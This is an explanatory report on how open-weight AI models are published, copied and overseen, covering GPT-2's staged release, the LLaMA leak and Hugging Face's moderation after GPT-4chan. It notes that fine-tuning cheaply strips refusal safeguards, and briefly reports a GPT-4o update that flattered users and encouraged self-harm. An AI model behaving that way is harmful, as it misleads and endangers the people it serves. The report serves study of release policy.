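# How release norms and community oversight shape each other in open-weight AI

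## How open-weight models are published, copied and overseen

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers learned in training that a model uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. People who download the weights can run the model on their own machines, study it, alter it and pass it on. A developer that keeps its weights private instead sells access to the model through an app or a programming interface. Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen are all open-weight models. So is gpt-oss, which OpenAI published in August 2025 as its first open-weight release since GPT-2 in 2019.

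Oversight of open-weight models is shared among the developers that publish them, the websites that host the files, the people who make new versions, the outside researchers who test them and the governments that write rules. These groups influence one another. For example, what a developer publishes determines how much outsiders can examine, and a flaw they find can change what the developer publishes next.

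### Weights, licences and derivatives

Most of these models are not open source, though people often call them that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, points out that most developers publish neither their training code nor their data, and that open-source software normally comes with a licence that places few conditions on users. Meta supplies the code for running Llama but not for training it, and Llama's licence restricts use. BLOOM, from the BigScience research collaboration, came with data and training code, but its licence also restricted use. Outsiders can therefore have much more to work with for one open-weight model than for another.

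To publish a model, the developer uploads the weight files to a hosting platform, most often Hugging Face, which holds more than two million models, and adds a licence and a model card. The model card describes how the developer made the model, how well it performs and what risks it carries. Some developers also attach an acceptable use policy, which lists the uses they forbid.

After that, other people modify the model. Some fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples to give it a new behaviour, such as drafting contracts or answering in a minority language. Others average its weights with those of another model, compress it until it fits on a laptop, or edit particular weights directly. Each of these changes produces a derivative, which other people may then modify in the same ways.

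The same techniques can undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) estimates that fine-tuning away a model's safeguards may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, even where the developer has built in some resistance. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also sometimes weakens a model's refusals by accident, a risk that the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists beside deliberate misuse. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, produced the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese developer that has a stake in the subject because it publishes open-weight models.

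### Why nobody can recall a release

Once weights are public, nobody can withdraw every copy. If the developer deletes the model's page, new visitors can no longer download it from there, but copies already downloaded are unaffected. According to Bengio and colleagues, removing a model from a platform such as Hugging Face or GitHub creates a significant barrier for casual bad actors, though a motivated one can usually find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere. When platforms act against a model, they mostly just make it harder to find.

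Tse and colleagues point out that a company can release a private model's weights whenever it likes but can never withdraw them. Once it releases them, it also gives up the controls that most safety plans for private models rely on, such as deciding who gets access, watching for abuse and rolling back a bad version. The provider of a hosted model can fix it for every customer at once, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version and hope that people switch.

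Because a release can't be undone, much of the argument about open weights concerns whether to publish them in the first place. The usual measure is marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded a high-level consensus in favour of judging openness this way. If a published model only repeats instructions that any search engine finds, its marginal risk is close to zero, however alarming the instructions look on their own. In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing project Drupal and counts himself "firmly in the open-weights camp", would also ask, before any government blocks a release, whether the ban would reduce the danger or only move the model to another country or channel.

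Comparing a model with what is already available is sensible but hard to do. Tse and colleagues say that most evaluations still do not do this systematically. For open weights, the comparison must also use the version a capable attacker could produce by fine-tuning, which can be much more dangerous than the published model.

The baseline of "what already exists" includes every earlier open release. Because nobody can take those releases back, the baseline can rise with each new model and hardly ever falls. A developer that compares its model with a rival's from last month may find very little added risk every time. If ten releases in a row each increased some danger by 2 per cent, together they would leave it about 22 per cent higher. Bengio and colleagues give the same warning without the arithmetic. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report that argues for tiered release, would tie the degree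 of openness to demonstrated safety and to context instead of choosing between open and closed. That would give developers more options, but somebody would still have to estimate the risk.

### Who can change what

Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil society groups, argues in its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) that responsibility for open models should be shared because several actors make and deploy them. It also complains that most attention goes to the original developer, overlooking those who later adapt the model, host it or build applications with it. Buytaert argues that responsibility should follow control, which raises the question of what each actor controls.

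The developer decides what goes into training, how much testing to do, what to document, which licence to attach and when to publish. After publication, it controls its own page on the platform and its next model.

A hosting platform can label, restrict or remove any file on its own servers, including a derivative whose maker ignores the developer's emails, but it has no power over files on other platforms' servers. It also has to find the offending file first, and Casper and colleagues report that platforms hosting very large numbers of models struggle to identify those that break their rules.

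The maker of a derivative model controls it, and European rules give some makers additional responsibilities. According to Tse and colleagues, under the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its "provider" if the changes significantly alter its generality, its capabilities or the systemic risk it poses.

Outside testers control nobody's copy except their own. What they have is a finding, and a choice of whom to tell.

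Governments can put duties on any of these people within their own territory, though it is easier to share a derivative across borders than to extend those duties abroad. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, has called on model providers and open-source communities to write shared rules, tell users about the risks and responsibilities of downloading a model, and specify prohibited uses.

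Companies that build products on a model also have a lot of control, since they decide which data and tools it can access and whether a person must approve its actions. Buytaert thinks governments should regulate each actor for the part it controls, just as carmakers, drivers and bars follow different road safety rules. He concedes that it is easier to say who should be held responsible after a harm than what the law should require beforehand. Yet both Bengio and colleagues and Tse and colleagues consider it unsettled who is accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful ends.

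### From a finding to a change

A feedback loop between a model's publisher and the people who examine it has four steps: someone finds a problem, the finding reaches a person or organisation, the recipient is able to act, and the action changes something. The loop can fail at any step. Failures at the third or fourth are easy to miss because the finding has already been published and everyone involved may feel that the problem is being handled.

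The developer of a hosted model can quickly reverse an update when evaluators find problems. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's open-weight models, which people download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could not have reversed that release, whatever evaluators found.

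Ordinary open-source software sits somewhere in between. When someone privately reports a security hole in Drupal, the project's security team keeps the report confidential while it prepares a fix, then publishes an advisory and tells site owners to upgrade. As with open weights, users have to install the fix themselves, but this is easier for site owners because they can keep their existing site. Someone who has fine-tuned a model generally has to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected weights and check the result again.

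Public warnings about unsafe models may not reach the developers who use them. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a scanning service run by the security company Protect AI had flagged as unsafe. They found 3,757 models, or 22 per cent, in use or at least mentioned, across 5,040 code repositories. Of the 16,977 models, 136 had served as the base for a total of 419 derivatives. The flags concern the security of the files, such as hidden code that runs when someone loads the model, and not what the model writes. A mention in code does not prove that anyone still runs the file, and the most-mentioned model is one that Hugging Face made for automated tests. But the warnings were public on the models' pages, and Nguyen and colleagues found no sign, in the recurring code patterns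 they extracted, of developers checking where a model came from.

Oversight can prompt action on copies already in circulation or changes to the next release. Takedowns, warnings, replaced files and voluntary upgrades only ever reach some of the existing copies. The developer controls all of the next release, so it can fully carry out changes to what it trains, tests, documents or withholds. The effect may also spread beyond one company, so a report that comes too late for one model's existing copies can still improve a competitor's next model. According to the Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), developers of closed models frequently adopt safety practices that began with open-weight ones, and open research also borrows from closed systems.

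### What the developer's choices leave to others

Release norms also shape what outsiders can test. With published weights, they can inspect a model's internal workings, or fine-tune it for misuse and measure the results, which no programming interface allows. Questions and answers alone give only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, as Tse and colleagues note, and tampering with the model gives a closer estimate. But without the training data, testers cannot repeat the training or directly check what the developer filtered out. Casper and colleagues ran into this problem when comparing attempts to remove hazardous material from training data, because model cards often omit how much the developer removed.

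They also read the technical reports and model cards of ten model families, the most downloaded one from each of ten organisations in 2025. The documents for six families mentioned keeping unsafe material out of the training data, and those for one, gpt-oss, reported tests in which the developer tampered with its own model. None mentioned staged release or any method for tracing derivatives. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, looked at 37 families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They found that one followed all four of the evaluation practices they propose, while most followed none. Stephen Casper co-wrote both papers, so the two counts are not fully independent. Developers may also run tests that they never write up, but outsiders cannot check those.

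Platforms also depend on licences and tags to oversee derivatives. A licence that forbids a use gives the platform a reason to act against a derivative, but only if the restriction is still attached, and often it isn't. A tag naming the base model lets the platform find the derivative if the base turns out to be faulty. Without that tag, someone has to infer the base model from the weights, and Casper and colleagues estimate that doing this for a whole platform would take millions of pairwise comparisons. Current methods also work poorly on merged models, and even worse when someone is trying to hide a model's origin.

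Fine-tuned models also tend to inherit the file format of the model they are built on. One sentiment classifier in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, with about 655,000 downloads, uses an older format that can run hidden code when the file is loaded. Four of its 24 fine-tuned descendants had moved to a safer format.

### An invented case

Suppose a developer publishes a base model on platform A. Within days, three derivatives appear. A health-software firm fine-tunes the model for clinics and uploads its version to platform A. A hobbyist compresses the model to run on a laptop and uploads that version to platform B. An anonymous account merges the model with an unrelated one, uploads the result to platform B without naming either parent, and stops posting. Meanwhile, several thousand people have saved one version or another to their own disks.

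In week two, a university researcher finds that the base model, when asked in Portuguese, recommends giving children ten times the safe dose of a common painkiller. Tests show the same error in all three derivatives. The researcher writes to the address on the model card, and the developer has corrected weights ready a week later.

| Actor | Copies it can still change | Copies out of its reach |
|---|---|---|
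| Developer | The base model on platform A, by replacing the files or adding a warning | All three derivatives and every saved file |
| Platform A | The base model and the clinic version, by label, restriction or removal | Everything on platform B and every saved file |
| Platform B | The laptop and merged versions, once it knows they are affected | Everything on platform A and every saved file |
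| Health-software firm | The clinic version, by fine-tuning again from the corrected base | Everything else |
| Hobbyist | The laptop version, by compressing the corrected base | Everything else |
| Anonymous account | The merged version, if its owner ever returns | Everything else |
| Researcher | None except a private copy | Everything else |
| Government | None directly; it can order a developer or platform in its territory to act | Platforms abroad and, in practice, saved files |
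| People with saved files | Their own | Everything else |

The hobbyist has the least to do, perhaps an afternoon's work. The firm has to fine-tune again and repeat whatever medical checks it did before, so the clinic version, where the error matters most, may well take longer to fix. The merged version is harder to deal with because only platform B can remove it, and nothing on its page connects it to the faulty base. Platform B will learn of the problem only if the researcher tests that model and reports it.

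Nearly everyone wants a wrong dose corrected. But if the researcher had instead found a way to get past the model's refusals, some people with saved files would keep the old version on purpose.

The developer can also add dosage questions in Portuguese to the tests it runs before releasing its next model, and if the researcher publishes the finding, other developers can do the same. That protects people who move to the new models, but someone who saved the original in the first week and never looked at its page again still has a model that gives the wrong dose.

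## GPT-2 and LLaMA: staged release and gated access

A developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, but it can release the model in stages or limit who may download it. OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in four stages in 2019. In 2023, Meta let only approved researchers download its language model LLaMA, and about a week later the files were circulating on public file-sharing networks. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes how anyone with a rented server could retrain the smallest GPT-2 at that price. Developers still delay releases; in 2026, for example, Z.AI held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety testing.

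### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The company had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, could continue an opening sentence for several paragraphs. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses OpenAI feared: misleading news, impersonation, automated abuse on social media, spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore published only a version with 124 million parameters and withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code.

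At that point OpenAI had no public schedule for releasing the rest. It called the decision an experiment and promised to discuss it again in six months. It admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to talk. It adopted the name "staged release" only in May, for publishing a family of models gradually so that people could study the effects of each before the next came out.

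| 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Code for generating text and a technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A template agreement for sharing models privately and the first version of a full report |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

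(OpenAI's early posts label the three smaller models 117M, 345M and 762M.)

Other groups influenced this timetable by showing what they could build. In May OpenAI published the 355M model partly because it judged that many of them could already train something as capable. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some developers also followed OpenAI's cautious approach. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington initially withheld the larger versions of Grover, a model that writes and detects fake news.

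### What the partners tested

OpenAI gave four research organisations early access to the larger models. Cornell University studied whether readers believed GPT-2's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon worked on bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting the output of fine-tuned versions.

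Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of the non-profit Politiwatch ran the reader surveys. In their early work, a person generated 20 continuations of a real New York Times article with each model and kept the most readable three or four. Readers found the 355M model's articles credible about 66 per cent of the time. The two larger models scored roughly 75 per cent, statistically similar to the real article. But these figures leave out the less readable outputs, and a spammer producing thousands of articles wouldn't read them all to pick the best.

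Kreps and McCain ran a second study without hand-picking the stories. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) includes it as an appendix. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three largest GPT-2 models, and a program removed stray text such as advertisements. For each model, 200 people recruited online each read one story and rated its believability, accuracy and clarity from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added up each person's ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10.

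The averages were 6.07 for the 355M model, 6.72 for the 774M and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, though Kreps and McCain expected it would be with more respondents. The full model received perfect marks on all three questions from 19 of 200 readers, compared with 14 for the 774M. OpenAI took the small difference in averages as a reason to release the full model. That reasoning is fair within the limits of the surveys, which tested one model at a time and used stories that all began from the same sentence about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. They provide little evidence about product reviews or phishing emails.

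Researchers at Middlebury fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist. They compared the resulting models' distinctive vocabulary and found that a clustering program could largely sort the outputs by ideology. The outputs were sometimes inconsistent, for example where a source text set out an opposing view in order to rebut it, but the models mostly produced consistent propaganda. The study did not test whether this propaganda would persuade anyone.

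OpenAI also built its own detector, which caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accuracy. If 1 post in 100 is synthetic and a detector misclassifies 5 per cent of both synthetic and human-written posts, most of the posts it flags will be human-written: out of 10,000 posts, it will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495.

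The November report has appendices from only Cornell and Middlebury and describes the Oregon and Texas work as still under way. The partners were not fully independent. In their journal article, Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) disclosed that OpenAI employed Brundage and had provided early access under a non-disclosure agreement. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral board should choose who gets early access during a staged release. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access for reporting unflattering findings.

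### Criticism and copies

The day after the February decision, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that academic researchers in language processing mostly disliked it. In reactions collected by the technology site Packt Hub, Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing reproducible science. Mark Riedl thought withholding the model made it seem more impressive while preventing anyone from replicating it.

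Zhang (2019), in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, made a more developed case for release. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. He argued that restricting access is the only protection against destructive technologies, but that deception loses most of its power once people know it is possible. Photoshop, in his view, did little damage because everybody has heard of it. He said that if OpenAI did want a delay, it should commit to a release date.

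The Photoshop comparison works better for fake news than for spam, because spam is profitable even if nearly everyone sees through it. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, also in The Gradient, defended OpenAI's decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to generate and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

Meanwhile, students were rebuilding GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) announced that he had trained a full-size version as an undergraduate in Munich, using free computing time from Google and spending 600 to 800 euros on other cloud costs. He planned to publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to, but decided against it after talking to other researchers.

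Leahy's copy of GPT-2 turned out to be much weaker than he had thought. His *Addendum* (2019) gives its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on three standard tests. On one of them, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and his model scored 109.47. He had at least as much hardware as OpenAI and had followed its paper as closely as he could, but the paper left out details of the training. So withholding the code did make copying harder, at least for one student working alone.

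In August 2019, shortly after OpenAI published the 774M version of GPT-2, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen released a replica of the 1.5-billion-parameter version, which OpenAI was still withholding. The two were master's students at Brown University with no previous experience in language modelling, but their model scored similarly to OpenAI's on most tests. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated in *OpenGPT-2* (2019) that the replica cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google provided. They had adapted the published code for Grover, so the Grover team's openness had weakened OpenAI's attempt to delay access. They argued that many others could do the same, and that large language models were the best tools for detecting generated text.

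Because OpenAI had kept its training data private, the students assembled a substitute, OpenWebText, from web pages linked on Reddit. For several weeks in early 2023 it was the most downloaded of the 20,000 datasets on Hugging Face, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). Facebook also trained its RoBERTa model partly on OpenWebText, and OpenAI built its 95 per cent detector on RoBERTa. OpenAI's defence against misuse of GPT-2 therefore relied partly on the students' substitute for the data it had withheld.

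A developer can delay a capability only for as long as every other group able to build it also holds back. For GPT-2, that restraint lasted about six months, longer than the number of replicators might suggest, and it depended on people talking to one another. Leahy announced his plans and listened to objections. But Gokaslan and Cohen tried several times, without success, to reach GPT-2's creators with technical questions, and OpenAI complained that it could rarely find out how other groups' replications were going. Once the Brown replica was public, keeping the original private could do little to limit access to the capability, though it inconvenienced people who preferred the original.

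### Did the waiting change anything?

In November OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its staff had monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation, and found some discussion of using GPT-2 but no sign that anyone was building anything with it. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion, which had declined by mid-May, to media attention around the launch. This suggests that publicity about a dangerous model had interested some of the people OpenAI was worried about. They also acknowledged that forum monitoring would miss governments and skilled criminals. As benefits, they cited useful applications of the smaller models, such as code completion and grammar correction.

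Some of the evidence weighed against release. Middlebury had shown that GPT-2 could produce propaganda, and the detector fell short of OpenAI's own standard. In its August announcement releasing the 774M model, OpenAI had written that the findings on how convincing people found synthetic text made it more cautious about releasing language models. It never said in advance what survey score or incident would stop the next step, so nobody can tell whether any result would have done so. In November, OpenAI conceded that others had released larger models since August, and said it had kept to its plan in order to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

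How staging affected OpenAI's decision to publish GPT-2 depends on what the company would have done otherwise. If it would have published everything in February, staging gained about six months before a replica appeared, and no finding visibly changed the company's course. But in February OpenAI said it was not releasing the trained model, and it did not promise to do so later. If it would otherwise have kept GPT-2 private, the months of watching the smaller versions probably made it more willing to publish. Based on the record, staging seems to have helped OpenAI become comfortable with a release more than it helped the company decide whether to go ahead.

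Much of the research could have happened without public release, since Cornell and Middlebury needed only private access. Publication added the chance to see what strangers would do with the models. The Cornell result made that more useful, because if readers found the 774M model nearly as credible as the full one, a lack of visible misuse of the 774M model was some evidence about both. That evidence was limited, though, because the 774M model had been public for less than three months.

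In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, said that staged release wasn't particularly useful for a model so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, wanted it to serve as a historical example for higher-stakes decisions later. Clark, by then at Anthropic, returned to the subject in a 2024 essay quoted in Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024). He compared forecasting AI risks to trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still get the timing badly wrong.

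### Solaiman's scale of release options

Irene Solaiman, who led the writing of OpenAI's report, later moved to Hugging Face. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places the many arrangements developers had by then tried, between secrecy and full publication, on a six-level scale.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most an announcement and selected outputs | DeepMind's Gopher |
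| Staged | Successive versions over time | GPT-2 in 2019 |
| Hosted | A website or app to use the model through | Midjourney |
| Programming interface | Queries from their own software, sometimes fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | The weights, data, code and documentation | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

Each step down the table lets outsiders study more and leaves the developer with less control. Staged release is an odd fit because it describes how a developer releases a model over time, rather than a final level of access. Solaiman notes that GPT-2 might now count as downloadable. It never became fully open, because OpenAI withheld the training data and code. Solaiman also treats gating, or restricting access to selected people, as a separate choice that a developer can combine with hosted, interface or downloadable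 access.

The scale let people discuss release without arguing over a single word. *Open for Business* (2023), a critique of how companies use the term "open", drew on it to show that the label covered systems ranging from nearly closed to fully documented. But the scale isn't a guide to which level a developer should choose, and Solaiman pointed out that no standards body existed to define a responsible release. She found that language models, especially powerful ones from large companies, had tended to become more closed since GPT-2. Staged release may have encouraged this, though she also observed that many more large companies had become able to build such models and keep them closed.

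### LLaMA and the limits of a gate

Solaiman warned in the same paper that gating is unreliable for downloadable models, because researchers share files within their own circles and the developer can't monitor them all. A recent example was Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI had planned to offer on its own servers before publishing the weights. The weights leaked after 12 days.

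Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. It came in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter version outperformed the far larger GPT-3 on most tests. Researchers could apply for the weights, which Meta granted case by case and only for non-commercial use. On 3 March, someone on the forum 4chan posted a link to the weights.

OpenAI's 2019 report had already noted that each additional partner makes a leak more likely. If every recipient has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the files on, independently of the others, the chance of a leak is about 0.4 per cent with four recipients and 63 per cent with a thousand. Giving access to a whole research community will therefore probably lead to a leak, even if nearly everyone admitted keeps their word.

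Meta sent takedown requests to sites hosting copies and kept accepting applications. Others were soon running the smallest version on laptops and fine-tuning the models. LMSYS, a research group, turned LLaMA into a chatbot called Vicuna, which Huang (2024) later examined as a release in its own right. To respect Meta's licence, LMSYS first published only the differences between Vicuna's weights and LLaMA's, so users still had to get the original weights elsewhere. Gated access still had some influence on people who wanted to follow the rules. But Meta no longer knew who had the model, so it could not tell whom to contact about a problem, which is the one practical advantage of an access list after release.

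Meta had found it easier to withdraw a hosted model. In November 2022, it took down a public demo of Galactica, a language model for science, within three days of launch, after users showed that it could generate disinformation.

In July 2023 Meta published Llama 2 for research and most commercial use. People still had to fill in a form and accept the licence terms, but they no longer had to be researchers. The leak had made strict gating look futile, though it is hard to say how much it influenced Meta, which also had commercial reasons to want developers building on its models. Companies can decide to release a model for such reasons without any new evidence about its safety. In an October 2022 email, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 "before Stability or someone else does" (from the court case Musk v. Altman, quoted in Willison,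 2026). He expected this to discourage rival releases and make it harder for new projects to get funding.

Meta did more safety work on Llama 2 than on its predecessor. This included training the chat versions to refuse harmful requests and red-teaming them, or deliberately testing them for bad behaviour. Meta published three sizes and held back a fourth, with 34 billion parameters, because it had not had enough time to red-team that model.

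## Hugging Face: from GPT-4chan to uncensored models

Meta could hold back a size of Llama 2 that it had not finished testing, but it has much less say over versions that other people make and upload. The platform that hosts the files, usually Hugging Face, decides whether to make those versions available.

Hugging Face began in New York in 2016 as a chatbot start-up and later turned to hosting other people's models and datasets. Gorwa and Veale (2024) report in *Moderating model marketplaces*, a study of how such platforms police uploads, that the company had no written rules for models when its first big controversy arose. It hosted more than 300,000 models by August 2023 and hosts over two million now. Hosting is free, but the company charges for computing power and for services that help customers deploy models. In 2023 investors including Google, Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia put in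 more than $200 million, at a valuation of about $4.5 billion. In September 2026 Nvidia announced that it was buying the company.

### GPT-4chan

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, presented GPT-4chan, which he called the worst AI ever. He had made it by fine-tuning GPT-J, EleutherAI's fully open language model, on a public dataset of more than 130 million posts from /pol/, a board on the forum 4chan that is notorious for racism and violent extremism. As a prank, he connected the model to a chatbot that posted anonymously on the same board more than 30,000 times before he switched it off.

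Kilcher also uploaded the model to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it with one click or try it on the page. A graduate student prompted the demo with four harmless tweets. One reply was a single racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory. The student described the results on the model's discussion page.

Well-known researchers objected too. They argued that the model had already caused harm or very likely would, that it was unethical to make it interact with 4chan's users, and that Kilcher had wanted the controversy.

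Hugging Face's terms of service, then a year old, allowed it to remove anything it had "a concern" about. But the company had no content policy that covered a case like this and none of the moderation systems that social networks have. Three days after the upload, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, joined the discussion. He called the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but offered to leave the model up if Kilcher added more warnings about its problems and switched off the demo and one-click deployment, so that using the model took some technical skill. Staff later decided to block access completely.

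Delangue's first offer had some merit. Researchers can use a model that writes hate speech to build and test software that detects it, and they could easily have run GPT-4chan without a demo. The conditions would mainly have deterred people who had come from YouTube for a laugh. But anyone running a harassment campaign could also have managed the extra steps.

Oversight was quick in this case. Outsiders noticed the problem within days and wrote about it where the platform's staff, who had the power to act, would see it. As usual with such blocks, people who had already downloaded the model still had it. Anyone with enough computing power could also have repeated the fine-tuning, because GPT-J and the 4chan posts were public. The biggest change was to the platform's rules, which Hugging Face began to write that summer.

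### Why a model is harder to judge than a post

One anonymous user objected to the block, saying that "a model is a tool". Gorwa and Veale agree that this makes moderation harder, though they don't conclude that platforms should leave models alone. A moderator can decide whether a post or video breaks a rule by reading or watching it, but nobody can judge a file of weights by reading it.

Part of the difficulty is that language models memorise some of their training text and will repeat it if someone supplies the words that came before. Researchers found that GPT-J had memorised at least 1 per cent of its training data. Gorwa and Veale compare a model that does this to a compressed file. If a simple prompt brings out an illegal document, hosting the model is much the same as hosting the document. But a platform usually can't see the training data, so it may not find out that a model contains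 such a document until people are already using it.

A model can also produce content that was not in its training data in that form. It may imitate a singer performing a song she never recorded, or assemble a profile of a private person from facts scattered across several websites. The law on this is patchy. British law on child abuse imagery covers data "capable of conversion" into an indecent image that looks like a photograph, and Gorwa and Veale have no doubt that some image generators would qualify under some conditions. They ask when a model becomes legally equivalent to an image it could make. This might happen when the uploader supplies a prompt that works, when such prompts circulate publicly, or as soon as the model is able to make the image.

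Gorwa and Veale describe three standards a platform could apply to how a model is used. It could judge the uploader's intended use from the model's name and description. It could act once it learned that somebody had misused the model, whatever the uploader intended. Or it could assess what people would probably do with the model, given its abilities. These resemble the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability (responsibility without proof of fault).

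Intent is the easiest standard to apply because the evidence is on the model's page. To know about misuse, somebody has to follow what happens elsewhere, and judging likely use takes testing and a good deal of foresight. GPT-4chan was an unusually easy case because its maker had described the misuse in a video, which most uploaders don't do.

GitHub, the code-hosting site that Microsoft owns, faced a similar dispute over hacking tools in 2021, when it removed code showing how to exploit flaws in Microsoft's email server software. Criminals were already attacking the software, but security researchers protested because they routinely publish such code once a fix is available. GitHub then drafted a ban on malware that supported ongoing attacks, consulted its users, and settled on a narrower rule about attacks that use GitHub's own servers to deliver malware. Such a rule would do little for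 Hugging Face, because a company can observe its own servers but people who download a model and misuse it do so on other machines.

### From no policy to a long one

In August 2022, two months after GPT-4chan, Hugging Face published a content policy that separated "human" content, such as comments, from "technical" content, such as models. The company set guidelines for comments but gave no principles for deciding which models could stay. It asked users for feedback on models in a public discussion.

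Hugging Face dropped the distinction in June 2023 and applied one list of prohibitions to everything on the site. Its *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) presents consent as the core value behind the new rules, including consent to what users see and to how models represent real people. The list covered hate speech, harassment, all sexual content involving minors, and sexual content used or created without the consent of the people it showed. To judge a model, the company would consider where it came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* sets out the same three considerations and describes a feature that lets users flag models.

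Hugging Face's current policy is dated 10 April 2025. ConductAtlas, an independent service that archives companies' terms, quotes the policy's cybersecurity clauses in *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. Hugging Face forbids content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", and content that attempts to generate malicious code. It promises immediate action against clear violations.

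These clauses mostly depend on purpose. The policy text quoted in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* sets a different standard for child sexual exploitation material and pro-terror material. Before uploading a model, users must take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that somebody could use it to generate either. This standard, the most demanding of Gorwa and Veale's three, requires uploaders to consider what strangers might do.

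Hugging Face added that duty to its terms after Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, raised concerns about compliance, including over models that produce fake nude images, which had harmed Australian school students (eSafety, 2025). If Hugging Face learns that an uploader has broken the new terms, it must enforce them, and the regulator can take action if it doesn't. The duty covers all account holders, so the Australian regulator's concerns changed the rules for uploaders in every country.

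Hugging Face and its uploaders have several measures available short of deleting a model.

| Measure | Who can apply it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Warning on the model's page | The uploader, sometimes at Hugging Face's request | Informs readers but leaves the files available |
| Gated access | The uploader; Hugging Face can also restrict access | Visitors must accept conditions, and may have to share contact details, before downloading |
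| Switching off the demo | The uploader, sometimes at Hugging Face's request | People have to run the model themselves |
| Unranking | Hugging Face | Makes the model less prominent on the site |
| Removal or disabled access | Hugging Face | Ends downloads from that page |
| Account suspension or termination | Hugging Face | Stops the uploader from using that account |

Gated access is an odd safeguard for a modified model, because the person who stripped the original's safeguards can also be the one who decides who gets the result. When Meta gated LLaMA, it was controlling access to a model it had made itself. Gating a modified model may discourage casual downloaders and give the uploader a list of names, but it doesn't assure Hugging Face or the original developer about who is on that list.

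Hugging Face does not seem to apply its rules consistently. In 2023 it removed a model that imitated the singing voice of China's leader, Xi Jinping. Staff cited the licence of the underlying voice software, which forbade political uses. But 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that the site continued to host models that did essentially the same with Joe Biden's voice. Hugging Face at first blacked out much of its public record of the takedown request, but after press coverage it revealed more and attributed the request to the rightsholder. Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether official pressure had prompted the request. They note that GitHub had apparently declined to remove similar voice models worldwide when Chinese authorities asked in 2021.

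Hugging Face lets uploaders choose any licence and says it will restrict content that violates a licence. Its staff may therefore have to decide what counts as "political" under terms that a third party wrote for different software.

### Most models have no community

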